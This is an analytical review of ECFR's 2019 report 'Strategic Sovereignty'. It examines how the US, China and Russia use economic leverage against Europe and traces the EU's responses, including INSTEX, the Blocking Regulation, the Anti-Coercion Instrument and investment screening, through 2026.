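# "Strategic Sovereignty" (2019): Leonard and Shapiro's Report on Europe's Capacity to Act

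## What is the report, and what does it mean by strategic sovereignty?

In June 2019 the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank on European foreign and security policy, published *Strategic Sovereignty: How Europe can regain the capacity to act*, a collection of seven essays. Its editors, Mark Leonard and Jeremy Shapiro, wanted to explain how the United States, China and Russia can override decisions that Europeans have already made, and what the European Union (EU) could do about it. They argue, roughly, that Europeans should stay in the markets and alliances they depend on, but prepare to bargain hard inside them and to retaliate if they must.

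Despite its name, ECFR is not an EU body, and it is separate from the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. It opened in October 2007, and by 2019 it had offices in seven European cities and an advisory council of more than two hundred politicians, officials, academics and business people. ECFR (2025) puts the advisory council at over 350 members and names donors that include the Open Society Foundations, the French and German foreign ministries, the European Commission and Google. ECFR is therefore trying to persuade some of the governments that fund it. It takes no collective positions, so each chapter presents its own writers' views, which sometimes differ between chapters.

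Leonard co-founded ECFR and directs it. In 2016 he edited *Connectivity Wars*, a collection on how governments fight one another through migration, finance and trade. Shapiro, ECFR's research director, worked at the US State Department from 2009 to 2013, partly on its policy planning staff. That is an unusual background for the co-editor of a report about resisting American pressure.

Leonard and Shapiro wrote the opening essay, "Empowering EU member states with strategic sovereignty", which states the general argument. Six specialist chapters follow. They also co-wrote the economics chapter with the economists Jean Pisani-Ferry, Elina Ribakova and Guntram Wolff. Ulrike Franke wrote about artificial intelligence, and Ellie Geranmayeh and Manuel Lafont Rapnouil wrote about American sanctions. Nick Witney, the first chief executive of the European Defence Agency, wrote about defence.

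The last two chapters are less central to the argument. In the first, Gustav Gressel discusses "hybrid threats", by which he means hostile acts short of violence, such as hacking or disinformation, that a state sponsors but can deny. He thinks Europeans should investigate these acts much more thoroughly and publish what they find. He also warns that their intelligence services depend heavily on the US, and writes that most European states could not stop terrorist attacks without American help. In the second, Anthony Dworkin and Richard Gowan argue that EU members should coordinate more closely in the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and similar bodies, because the US, China and Russia each try to divide them.

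The six chapters contain 56 recommendations. Leonard and Shapiro (2019) write in *A player not a pawn*, a short summary published that December, that ECFR's researchers developed them in consultation with eight EU governments and the EU's diplomatic service. The editors admit that the list looks at first like "something of a grab bag". In the opening essay, they try to show that the problems have a common cause, and they begin with Iran.

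### The Iran episode of 2018

In 2015 Iran agreed with the US, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme, and in return the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. European companies returned to Iran. The French energy company Total signed a contract in July 2017 to develop part of South Pars, a large gas field, and Iran Air ordered 100 planes from Airbus.

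On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the US would leave the Iran nuclear deal and bring its sanctions back. European governments kept supporting the deal, and Iran was still complying with it. But the US used secondary sanctions to threaten companies rather than governments. Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil explain that primary sanctions apply to the sanctioning country's own people and firms, goods that originate there and transactions on its territory, while secondary sanctions threaten foreigners. A French company that deals with a sanctioned Iranian firm may lose access to the American financial system, even if nothing in the deal touches the United States. American officials deny that this imposes US law abroad, because in their view a foreign company just has to choose between two markets.

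The choice was easy for Total because it had far more at stake in the US than in Iran. According to its May 2018 press release, *US withdrawal from the JCPOA* (the Iran nuclear deal), American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, American investors held more than 30% of its shares, and it had over $10 billion of capital at work in the US. It had so far spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. Total said it would wind the project up by 4 November unless the US granted a waiver protecting it from secondary sanctions. In August, Iran's oil minister said Total had officially left, the South China Morning Post reported.

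Airbus lost its Iranian business for a different legal reason. More than 10% of the parts in its jets came from American suppliers, according to BloombergQuint's *Trump Exit From Iran Pact Halts $40 Billion Boeing, Airbus Deals* (2018), so US export rules applied to the planes it was selling to an Iranian company. Airbus needed an American licence, and the US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said he would revoke it. By then, Fortune (2018) reported, Airbus had delivered three of the 100 planes. Leonard and Shapiro mention Total and Airbus together, but the legal difference affects what Europe could do. A way of paying Iran without American banks might have helped Total a little, but it would not have helped Airbus, because its planes would still have contained American parts.

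On 5 November, the day American sanctions on Iranian financial institutions returned, SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service that banks use for most cross-border payments, announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks. Radio Farda's *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access*, a Reuters report, says that the US government had told SWIFT it could face sanctions if it did not comply, while an EU law, the Blocking Regulation, exposed it to European penalties if it did. SWIFT called the step regrettable and did not mention the sanctions. In the opening essay, Leonard and Shapiro write that SWIFT "suspended Iran", which is a slight overstatement.

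Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil explain American leverage with "weaponised interdependence", an idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Farrell and Newman point out that economic networks have hubs, and that a state that controls a hub can coerce everyone who has to use it. People used to assume that economies that depend on each other would not try to hurt each other, because each side could do so. The dollar and the American banking system are such hubs. Even a small German manufacturer that sells nothing in America needs a bank, and the bank needs dollars. Companies also avoid business that might be legal, because nobody knows exactly how the US Treasury will interpret its own rules.

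Leonard and Shapiro saw the failure on Iran as a new kind of failure. Europeans had failed before, over the wars in the Balkans and again in 2003, when France and Germany refused to join the American-led invasion of Iraq and other European governments supported it. Such failures were usually blamed on Europeans having no common strategy, disagreeing among themselves, or refusing to spend the money. Leonard and Shapiro argue that none of these explanations applied to Iran. Europeans had a long-term strategy and had persuaded the Chinese, the Russians and eventually the Americans to support it. They stayed united after Trump left the nuclear deal and were willing to commit resources, but they still lost. The editors conclude that the structure of the world order had changed.

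This has some merit. Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil recall that in the early 1980s the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from selling equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European executives said openly that they would disregard the American sanctions if their own governments told them to, and the US lifted the sanctions after an outcry in Europe. By 2018 the European and American financial systems were so closely integrated that Total's managers could not consider defying US sanctions.

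But the same chapter weakens the claim that Europeans were united. Some European countries asked the US for their own exemptions so that they could keep buying Iranian oil, while other EU members wanted to negotiate together. Italy and Greece got waivers, which the US declined to renew in April 2019. Many governments, especially in eastern Europe, were anxious to avoid a fight with the US. Europeans agreed that the nuclear deal was worth keeping, but not on how much they would give up to keep it. American financial power was the larger cause, but on this reading division among Europeans also played a part, as it had over Iraq and the Balkans.

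### The argument

Leonard and Shapiro do not set out their reasoning in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. Rival powers use trade, finance and investment as instruments of foreign policy.
2. The EU's institutions assume that they do not.
3. European countries have enough combined power to resist.
4. They should therefore organise that power so that they can use it.

The report supports its opening claim with examples besides Iran. Leonard and Shapiro point out that the Trump administration used American economic weight to get an immigration deal out of Mexico and to oppose Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. China invests with political aims, Russia uses its energy supplies as leverage, and Turkey does the same with its control over migration. The editors hedge about whether great powers ever really kept economics and security apart. In the economics chapter, Leonard,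 Shapiro and their co-authors suggest that the EU may simply have been lucky that for decades the US protected it and no serious power chose to challenge it.

The claim about institutions is central to the argument. EU countries have given most of their external economic powers to common bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates trade agreements for all of them and enforces competition law, including the rules on when governments may subsidise companies. National governments have kept most of foreign and security policy, above all defence and relations with the big powers. When they act together on foreign policy, they normally need unanimity, so any one of them can block a decision.

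This works well enough as long as outsiders also treat the two fields separately. When they do not, the people in Brussels who hold the economic tools have no mandate to use them for strategic ends, and the people in national capitals who worry about strategy do not hold the tools. It also opens a way in. The authors of the economics chapter write that Chinese economic influence led Hungary, Greece and Slovenia to block or dilute EU positions on human rights and the South China Sea. A company's investment in one country can in this way buy a veto over the foreign policy of all of them. (Dworkin and Gowan are more careful about one such case. They say only that China "allegedly" used its leverage to make Greece stop a common EU position at the UN Human Rights Council in 2017.)

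The report's least supported claim is that the EU could end its vulnerability with the markets, military budgets and diplomatic weight it already has. Leonard and Shapiro largely assert this without arguing for it. A few pages later they describe how exposed Europe is to American financial pressure, and they say that genuine autonomy in defence would take decades. *European Strategic Autonomy* (2019), published three months earlier by the German foreign-policy institute SWP, describes Europe's power as more uneven, and is more convincing. It finds that the EU can hold its own in data protection and in trade, where it has exclusive authority, but that the quarrel over Iran showed how hard it is to do the same against American political and economic pressure. If this is right, Leonard and Shapiro's claim is true in some fields and doubtful in others, and much depends on whether Europeans can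 use their strength in trade to make up for their weakness in finance.

Leonard and Shapiro think the EU lacks three things it needs to organise that power: coordinated decisions, capabilities in particular fields, and the habit of bargaining. The EU can react to one sanctions crisis, they argue, but nobody is responsible for anticipating the next one and preparing countermeasures. They would give that job to new committees and offices in Brussels with links to national governments. They are much less definite about how to keep 27 or 28 governments in line. The options they raise are majority voting, penalties for governments that break ranks, not interfering in member states' domestic affairs in return for loyalty on foreign policy, and spending more on each region's own security fears. They recommend majority voting only for positions in multilateral debates, chiefly on human rights, and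 otherwise expect governments to make a deal.

### Strategic sovereignty and its two rivals

Leonard and Shapiro define strategic sovereignty as the ability of Europeans to "decide their policies for themselves and bargain effectively within an interdependent system". "Sovereignty" here means the capacity to achieve what Europeans want, if they have a clear and shared idea of what that is. "Strategic" limits the term to rules and competition at the global level, not the details of national life. Leonard and Shapiro want Europeans to recover this sovereignty from the US, China and Russia, without member states giving any up to Brussels. In making this point, they borrow a phrase from the historian Alan Milward, who argued that European integration had rescued the nation state.

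The definition describes what Europeans could do if they agreed, and agreement is often the difficult part. It is also more modest than some of what the editors wrote elsewhere. In an article for the Berlin Policy Journal, they say that a reinvigorated European sovereignty would let Europeans trade and invest "with whomever they please", which nobody who has to bargain can count on.

Leonard and Shapiro thought that two other terms already in use had too many unwanted associations. "Strategic autonomy" comes from defence policy. It appears in EU documents such as the 2016 Global Strategy, usually in passages about strengthening the EU's common security and defence policy. Leonard and Shapiro think it suggests that Europeans want to act alone and escape interdependence, and they cite ECFR research in which many EU capitals understood it as anti-American.

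That objection is to how people hear the term, and it has less force against careful definitions. Researchers at SWP define strategic autonomy as the ability to set priorities and make decisions in foreign and security policy, together with the means to carry them out, with partners "or if need be alone". They add that it does not mean autarchy, isolation or the rejection of alliances. Leonard and Shapiro would have to reject little of this apart from the words about acting alone. Two of their own contributors, Dworkin and Gowan, still use the older term, moving from "European sovereignty" to "strategic autonomy" within a few lines.

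"European sovereignty" is the more political phrase. President Emmanuel Macron of France made it his theme in a speech at the Sorbonne in 2017, and Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, took it up the following year. People associate sovereignty with nation states, so a European version sounds like a plan to move it from national capitals to Brussels. The SWP researchers noticed a similar problem in Germany, where people tend to understand the word in terms of constitutional law and Macron's speech translated badly. Leonard and Shapiro keep the word "sovereignty", but they add "strategic" and explain the term at length to prevent the misunderstanding.

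### A worked case: US sanctions on trade with China

An example makes the differences easier to see. Leonard and Shapiro ask what would happen if the US restricted European trade with China, which they put at around €1 billion a day, as it had restricted trade with Iran. They do not work through the case, but their definitions can be applied to it. Suppose the US government tells European companies to stop dealing with a long list of Chinese firms or lose access to American banks and customers.

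If Europe is simply dependent on the United States, US sanctions on China would repeat what happened with the Iran sanctions in 2018, on a much larger scale. Governments would protest, but each company would decide for itself whether trading with China was worth the risk. According to Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil, the EU exported goods worth €11 billion to Iran, €198 billion to China and €376 billion to the United States in 2017. Many exporters would reluctantly give up the Chinese market, and banks would probably leave before them. Europe's official policy towards China would stay the same but have very little effect.

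If Europeans had autonomy in the strong sense that Leonard and Shapiro dislike, they could ignore the threat, because they would have their own payment systems and technology and would rely little on the American market. But they would have spent many years and a great deal of money cutting ties that make them richer, and they would have damaged an alliance on which their defence still depends.

With strategic sovereignty, the ties and the threat remain, but Europeans have prepared a response in advance. The EU might already have told the US which American interests would suffer in return, and governments might have agreed to share the losses of whichever country or company the US targeted first. Some payments could go through channels that avoid American banks. The dispute would then be between governments, where Europe has some influence, instead of between the US Treasury and a frightened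 bank in Milan. It might well end in a compromise. Europeans could agree to stop selling certain technologies to China but insist on keeping the rest of the trade. That would still be sovereignty in the editors' sense, because Europeans would have made the decision themselves.

All this assumes that European governments want roughly the same thing from China, and want it enough to quarrel with the US. An eastern European government that relies on American troops to deter Russia might prefer to give way immediately. If the US offered it an exemption, as it did for Italian and Greek purchases of Iranian oil, the common European response could collapse before anyone had used it.

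## How did the report propose to resist American financial and military leverage?

In 2019, Europe lacked the tools it would need for a prepared response to American sanctions on trade with China. "Strategic Sovereignty" proposed some in each of its chapters on economics, sanctions and defence, but the chapters disagreed about which would work.

### Why a European company obeys Washington

If a European government wants a hospital equipment maker to keep selling to a country under US sanctions, the company first needs a way to get paid. Much of world trade is conducted in dollars, and banks often go through dollars when exchanging euros for a third currency. Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil note that EU countries paid 80% of their energy import bills in dollars, though only 2% of their energy came from the US. Dollar payments usually pass through American banks, where the US Treasury has jurisdiction.

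Asking to be paid in euros doesn't protect a company from American sanctions, because its bank has American business to protect. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can blacklist a foreign bank or company, which freezes its assets and more or less shuts it out of global finance. Public ownership offers little protection. The European Investment Bank, the EU's own lender, declined to handle Iranian business because it raises money on American capital markets. The French state bank Bpifrance said it would set up a payment channel to Iran, then dropped the plan.

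If the company sells in the United States, it could lose those customers too. In the economics chapter, Leonard, Shapiro and their co-authors write that the US has also threatened to refuse entry to the directors of companies that break its sanctions.

The company may also give up legal business because the rules are unclear, as happened with Iran. Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil write that OFAC answered European governments' questions about the rules slowly or inadequately, and that most commentators thought this was deliberate. Some European banks even refused payments for humanitarian goods that the US sanctions allowed. The company faces all these risks if it stays, but only its own government's disapproval if it leaves.

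### INSTEX and the Blocking Regulation

France, Germany and the UK set up INSTEX in January 2019 so that trade with Iran would not need cross-border payments. If a German company sells Iran €1 million of medicine and an Italian company buys €1 million of Iranian pistachios, the Italian buyer pays the German seller inside Europe. A sister company in Iran arranges for the Iranian buyer of the medicine to pay the pistachio exporter. This only works if trade flows both ways in similar amounts. Once Europeans stopped buying Iranian oil in 2019, they were selling Iran much more than they bought, so there were not enough euros in the system to pay the European exporters.

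Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil wanted to expand INSTEX. They hoped that most or all EU members would join, that it would move beyond humanitarian goods, and that it might one day become the basis of a European trading system separate from American banks. They accepted that the US might put sanctions on it. In the economics chapter they co-wrote, Leonard and Shapiro argued that such vehicles "will never lead to significant outcomes", because the US can punish the trading company however it is paid. Yet in their opening essay they recommended giving every member state a seat on INSTEX's board. Perhaps they valued it as a show of unity, but they didn't explain why it was worth governments' effort if it would achieve so little.

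INSTEX achieved very little. On 31 March 2020, the three founding governments announced in the German Federal Foreign Office's *INSTEX successfully concludes first transaction* (2020) that medical goods had reached Iran. That sale, worth about €500,000, was the only one. The ten countries that by then owned INSTEX voted to dissolve it on 9 March 2023. Britain, France and Germany blame Iran in the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), saying it blocked every later proposal for political reasons.

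Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* puts most of the blame on the Europeans. Its writer had co-authored the first public proposal for such a company, and so had a reason to think the idea was sound and the execution poor. But the details support the criticism. Finance ministries and central banks often resisted helping, governments never found a way to supply the missing euros, and an attempt to get a French banking licence stopped in early 2022. Both accounts may be right, but neither shows whether INSTEX could have withstood American sanctions, because it never handled goods that the US prohibited.

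The EU adopted the Blocking Regulation in 1996, in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Libya and Iran, to make companies more afraid of European penalties. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists and allows them to sue for damages in European courts. In the 1990s it helped persuade the Clinton administration to spare European companies. The EU extended it to the restored Iran sanctions in 2018, but Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil could not confirm that any government had investigated or fined a company for leaving Iran. Most of the companies and legal experts they interviewed did not expect anyone to enforce it.

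One difficulty with the EU's blocking statute is that it punishes the same companies that the US is threatening. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary had cancelled the phone contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. The court held that a company may have to prove that obeying the US was not its reason for cancelling, but that judges must also consider how much the company would lose by continuing. Companies with large American businesses therefore have a defence, and they are also the most likely to stop dealing with Iran.

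### The euro, bank cards and international judges

The authors of both chapters wanted the euro to become a more serious rival to the dollar. In 2017 central banks held 63% of their reserves in dollars and 20% in euros, according to the economics chapter. Sterling and the yen had about 5% each, and the Chinese renminbi 1%. The chapter's authors recommend three reforms:

- Europe should have integrated capital and banking markets, large enough for foreign investors to buy and sell easily.
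- The euro area should have a common safe asset, roughly a European equivalent of US Treasury bonds. Investors who wanted safety in euros mainly bought German government bonds, and there were too few of them.
- The European Central Bank (ECB) should offer more swap lines, which are arrangements to supply euros to foreign central banks. A bank outside the euro area will do business in euros more readily if it knows that its central bank can get them in a crisis.

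Governments have done some of this. In 2020 the EU agreed to borrow up to €750 billion jointly for its pandemic recovery fund, and the ECB opened new lines for lending euros to central banks outside the euro area. But the borrowing was meant to be temporary, and Europe's capital markets are still largely national. At the end of 2024 the euro still made up about 20% of global currency reserves. The dollar's share had fallen to about 58%, but central banks had mostly moved into currencies other than the euro.

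Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil also warned that the US could use Visa and Mastercard against individuals. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague over its cases concerning Americans and Israelis. Nicolas Guillou, one of the sanctioned judges, is French and has said he lost his accounts with American companies and the use of most bank cards, although he lives and works in Europe. He asked the EU to use the Blocking Regulation, but by the end of 2025 the EU had not extended it to these sanctions.

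A digital euro, electronic cash issued by the ECB, could help someone in Guillou's position to pay in shops, but it would be much less useful to a company with customers in America. In October 2025 the ECB said that it could begin a pilot in mid-2027 and issue the currency in 2029, if the EU passed the necessary law in 2026. Even then, the currency would arrive ten years after the report.

### SWIFT and Russian gas

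In 2019, Europeans worried that the US would force SWIFT, the payment messaging service, to cut off countries they wanted to trade with. Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil thought building a replacement would take too long. They suggested a new version of the Blocking Regulation that would forbid SWIFT to obey American secondary sanctions. The US would then have to decide whether to punish a service that its own banks needed. They also raised the possibility of Belgium nationalising SWIFT, or threatening to, though they saw why the EU was reluctant.

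The report's mildest proposal, which has held up worst, was for members of the International Monetary Fund to agree that no country could restrict SWIFT unilaterally, even for national security, with a possible exception for banks under UN Security Council sanctions. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks. It added Sberbank, the largest, that June. The proposed agreement would have forbidden this, since Russia can veto any Security Council sanctions. "Strategic Sovereignty" warned about outside control of SWIFT but barely considered when Europeans might want to use it for sanctions themselves.

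The EU at first left Sberbank and Gazprombank connected to SWIFT, because Europeans paid for Russian energy through them. "Strategic Sovereignty" had said in a footnote to its economics chapter that Russia's "ability to wield the energy weapon is in decline", citing more varied suppliers, a more open gas market and new pipelines between European countries. But in 2021 Russia still supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports. During 2022 it cut off one customer after another, and that August the European benchmark gas price went above €300 per megawatt-hour, compared with around €20 in early 2021.

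The footnote was badly wrong about the next three years, and better about the longer run. Europeans replaced most of the gas, partly through the connections mentioned in the report, and kept supporting Ukraine. They paid a great deal to do so. Much of the replacement was liquefied gas from the United States, so Europe became more dependent on the country that most of the report is about.

### Retaliation, and the problem of defence

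The economics chapter relied on retaliation because separate payment channels seemed unlikely to work. It argued that the European market was big enough for a threat of countermeasures to "weigh significantly on US unilateralism". Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil suggested that if the US fined a European company, the EU could freeze American companies' assets in proportion. It could also require foreign banks to apply for licences, and revoke the licences of banks that enforced US sanctions against Europeans. They hoped the EU would rarely have to use these measures, and wanted compensation for European companies caught in the dispute.

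A threat to retaliate depends on the other side believing it, and Europe's reliance on American troops and nuclear weapons makes its threat less credible. The US doesn't have to threaten to withdraw them, because governments that fear Russia will think of the possibility themselves. In its economics chapter, "Strategic Sovereignty" admits that some member states rely too heavily on American protection to resist Washington on almost anything. This is a serious problem for its proposal, because retaliation needs the support of many of these governments.

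Witney (2019), in *Building Europeans' capacity to defend themselves*, opens with a fictional war. Trump announces on Twitter that he is pulling American troops out of Europe, Russia invades the Baltic states and fires a nuclear missile at a German division in Poland, and the US does not respond in kind. Witney thinks this is improbable, but plausible enough that defence planners can no longer ignore it.

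Witney cites an estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, that European NATO members would have to invest $288 billion to $357 billion over 20 years to win a regional conventional war against Russia without the US. That is about $14 billion to $18 billion a year, when the EU's 28 members were already spending roughly $288 billion a year on defence. On these figures Europeans could afford the investment, but they would need two decades and much more cooperation than they had ever managed. The estimate leaves out nuclear weapons, and Witney doubts how useful conventional self-sufficiency would be without them.

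Witney wanted Europeans to build up their forces mainly through NATO, because most of their military chiefs had never taken the EU's defence planning very seriously. NATO aimed to be able to fight either one very large war or two major and six smaller operations at once. He took up a suggestion by two American analysts that the European members should be able to carry out one major and three smaller operations with little or no American help. He also proposed a European base in Poland, "Fort Charlemagne", in answer to the Polish government's idea of a "Fort Trump". Under his plan, Europeans would take over peacekeeping in Kosovo and do more in Africa, and France and Britain would begin extending their nuclear protection to the rest of Europe.

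Witney advises Europeans not to talk about sovereignty in defence at all. He would rather they say they are taking on more of the burden of defending Europe, to avoid provoking the American withdrawal they fear. This advice is sensible but hard to combine with threatening to freeze American companies' assets.

Witney's doubts about the EU's own defence projects were common. Claudia Major (2019), in *The Role of Capabilities in the Transatlantic Defense Relationship*, found that many of the projects reflected what governments could offer, not necessarily what Europe needed. Europeans have since moved some way towards his plan, mostly because of Russia's war in Ukraine and pressure from Trump. In 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035. Germany is stationing a permanent brigade in Lithuania, which closely resembles his proposed Fort Charlemagne, and in July 2025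 Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces. But the next big dispute with Washington began only six years into his twenty-year timetable, when Ukraine still needed American weapons and intelligence.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

In 2019 the EU had no legal procedure for the kind of retaliation the report recommended. In 2020 an ECFR task force led by Jonathan Hackenbroich proposed a "collective defence instrument" against economic coercion, and the next year he and Pawel Zerka published a more detailed design. The European Parliament and some governments were also asking for the same thing. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2021, and the Anti-Coercion Instrument came into force in December 2023.

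The law covers cases in which a foreign country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The Commission has up to four months to examine a case. It then asks the Council, where national governments vote, to decide that coercion is taking place. This takes a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU next tries to negotiate. If talks fail, the Commission can impose countermeasures, under the supervision of a committee of national representatives. Besides tariffs, it can use other measures, such as restrictions on services, investment, intellectual property rights or access to public contracts.

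No single government can veto the decision, which removes one of the weaknesses the report described. But a few large countries can still block it, and the procedure is slow.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The first big test came in 2025, when Trump announced high tariffs on European goods and threatened to raise them to 30%. The EU prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American exports, but did not impose them or use the Anti-Coercion Instrument. In July it accepted a 15% US tariff on most of its exports and promised to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. François Bayrou, then the French prime minister, described the deal as submission. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, defended it partly on grounds of security and Ukraine. Leonard and Shapiro had worried about this connection between defence and trade.

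The Greenland dispute matched the legal definition of coercion much more closely. On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them in the EU, until Denmark agreed to sell Greenland. Macron called for the use of the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the Parliament suspended its approval of the trade deal, and the €93 billion package was ready to take effect within weeks. Trump dropped the threat on 21 January after meeting NATO's secretary general. How much the EU's preparations contributed is unclear, because financial markets had also fallen and NATO had offered talks on Arctic security. The episode lasted four days, whereas the Commission's examination of a case may by itself take four months.

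The EU has a good case for restraint, and leaving a deterrent unused does not by itself mean that it has failed. The EU sells the US more than €500 billion of goods a year, and its own consumers and manufacturers would pay for tariffs on American products. The US could also respond by restricting gas, weapons or cloud services. Waiting helped somewhat, because in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs that the EU had chosen not to fight.

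What happened later in 2026 fits this argument less well. The Trump administration replaced the cancelled tariffs with temporary ones. In June the Council adopted two regulations to implement the EU's tariff commitments under the deal, as EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) reports. A month later the temporary tariffs were running out, and the headline of Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026) indicated that the EU was expected to accept new ones. In November the White House proposed a new 15% tariff on EU goods after investigating "excess manufacturing capacity", according to NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026). The Commission objected. The EU had accepted the same rate in 2025, so the US may only be putting the old deal on a new legal basis. Even so, European concessions did not bring much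 certainty about tariffs.

Trump has also threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries that plan new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. This threat is plainly meant to change tax policy, which is the kind of pressure the Anti-Coercion Instrument is meant to counter. A general tariff might instead be ordinary protectionism.

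In GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, published in November 2026, trade-policy researcher Lukas Schaupp argues that governments never get as far as discussing countermeasures because they hesitate at the first vote, on whether coercion is happening. He would let the Commission make that finding and leave the response to member states. A summary of the French edition, Fondation Robert Schuman's *Faire payer la coercition économique*, adds that member states should share the cost of any retaliation against them, as Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil had also urged.

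This would probably help, because governments would be embarrassed to ignore a formal finding. But the same hesitant governments would still have to agree on what to do next. Schaupp seems to recognise this. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026), an essay published the same week, says that Europe already has the tool it needs against coercion and that the real constraint is political.

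## What did the report say about technology, China and AI, and how has it held up?

In the economics chapter, Leonard, Shapiro and their co-authors described the United States as an ally that had begun to misuse its position. They saw China as a different kind of problem because they thought the Chinese Communist Party did not separate business from politics at all, which worried them in three ways.

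One was China's influence over individual member states and, through their vetoes, over the whole EU. In March 2018, for instance, every EU member of the UN Human Rights Council abstained on a Chinese resolution that redefined the defence of human rights as cooperation between states. Some were too vulnerable to Chinese pressure to oppose it, so abstaining together was the only way to avoid a split. The authors also disliked the "16+1" group, in which China dealt directly with central and eastern European governments, and Italy's decision in March 2019 to join the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. The three Baltic states left the 16+1 in 2021 and 2022, and Italy left the Belt and Road in 2023.

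They also worried that China mixed commercial and strategic aims. A Chinese company might buy a European one because the Communist Party wanted its technology, and Chinese law lets the government force private companies to work with its intelligence services. The chapter's example is Silex Microsystems, a Swedish company whose sale to Chinese investors in 2015 helped China acquire an important chip technology. Europeans could not easily do the same in China, which restricted their investments and often made them hand over technology to enter its market.

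Their remaining concern was that China ignored multilateral rules when it suited it. It made Belt and Road loans outside the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that deals jointly with countries unable to repay, and it might take control of a port if a loan went unpaid. But the authors thought Chinese investment could be very useful to the recipient countries, and they advised the EU to check the evidence for itself instead of echoing American officials. They also opposed cutting economic ties with China, because the EU depended more on foreign trade than the US did and because cutting ties would subordinate the EU to American interests.

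### Mergers, subsidies and takeovers

In its chapter on technology, "Strategic Sovereignty" argued that technological independence was impossible in an open economy. But it said the EU, with 450 million people even without Britain, could aim to master the technologies its resilience depended on, such as digital networks, cloud computing, genomics and AI. Europeans had already tried to do this in aviation and satellite navigation. The chapter left how to build up these technologies to others and concentrated on three defensive policies.

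In February 2019 the European Commission blocked a merger between the rail businesses of Siemens and Alstom. The merger's supporters wanted a European company big enough to compete with CRRC, China's state-owned trainmaker, and the French and German economy ministers then proposed that national governments should be able to overrule such decisions. Leonard, Shapiro and their co-authors opposed relaxing competition law in this way. They argued that strong competition at home often helps companies succeed abroad, and that weakening it was unlikely to help companies enter the Chinese market. Competition law exists to protect consumers from powerful producers, and if politicians decided the cases, those producers would lobby them.

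They allowed one exception, for cases where blocking a merger would let a foreign company dominate a key network. The EU's foreign policy chief could then invoke a security clause, on narrow grounds defined in advance, and the commissioners would decide together whether to overrule the competition commissioner. The EU has not introduced this clause, which would have changed less than it seems because the commissioners already adopt merger prohibitions collectively.

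The authors preferred to deal with companies like CRRC by targeting their subsidies. EU governments needed the Commission's approval to subsidise a company, but foreign governments did not. The World Trade Organization's rules were slow, relied on governments to report their own subsidies, and covered only goods. The authors wrote that if those rules proved inadequate, the EU should consider applying its own competition instruments to foreign state aid.

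The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which the EU adopted at the end of 2022, does roughly this, for services as well as goods. Companies must tell the Commission about large takeovers and bids for public contracts if they have had substantial support from governments outside the EU, and the Commission can forbid the deal or attach conditions. The first in-depth investigation under the regulation, in 2024, concerned CRRC, which withdrew its bid to sell trains to Bulgaria. This is only one tender, but it suggests that Europe could restrain CRRC without creating a European champion.

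This closely resembles the chapter's proposal, but there is no good evidence that the report led to it. Three months before the report, in a March 2019 strategy paper on China, the Commission had already promised to work out how to fill the gaps in EU law on foreign state financing. The economics chapter cites that paper.

In the opening essay, Leonard and Shapiro are much more relaxed about helping European industry. They complain that state-aid rules make it hard to support strategic industries such as AI, and propose a task force, including industry representatives, to suggest exceptions to state-aid and competition policy for the EU's national leaders to approve. Yet in the economics chapter they warn that state aid for technology "can easily become inefficient jobs programmes". The two positions are partly compatible, since subsidising a new industry is different from letting two large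 companies merge. But it is hard to see how a task force that includes industry and reports to national leaders would avoid the lobbying they fear in the economics chapter.

European governments have since moved towards the opening essay's position, with mixed results. Germany promised the American company Intel almost €10 billion for two chip factories in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled them in 2025.

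The economics chapter's boldest proposal was to let the EU block foreign investments on security grounds. Under a regulation the EU had just adopted, governments and the Commission would share information about sensitive investments, but each government would decide for itself. The authors thought this was inadequate, because a company that buys its way into one member state gets access to the whole single market. They wanted the Commission to be able to recommend blocking an investment and the Council to decide by qualified majority, so a government could have been outvoted on an investment in its own country. To make this easier to accept, they suggested a fund that would offer governments an alternative source of money.

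New screening rules came into force on 16 July 2026, with an 18-month transition, according to Romania Insider's *The European Union strengthens FDI screening*. Every member state must now set up a screening system that covers sectors including AI, critical raw materials and military equipment. The rules also apply to foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary in the EU. But national governments keep the final decision, according to *AB, stratejik sektörlerdeki yabancı yatırımları sıkı denetimden* from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The EU has adopted the common procedures that the chapter wanted, but not the vote.

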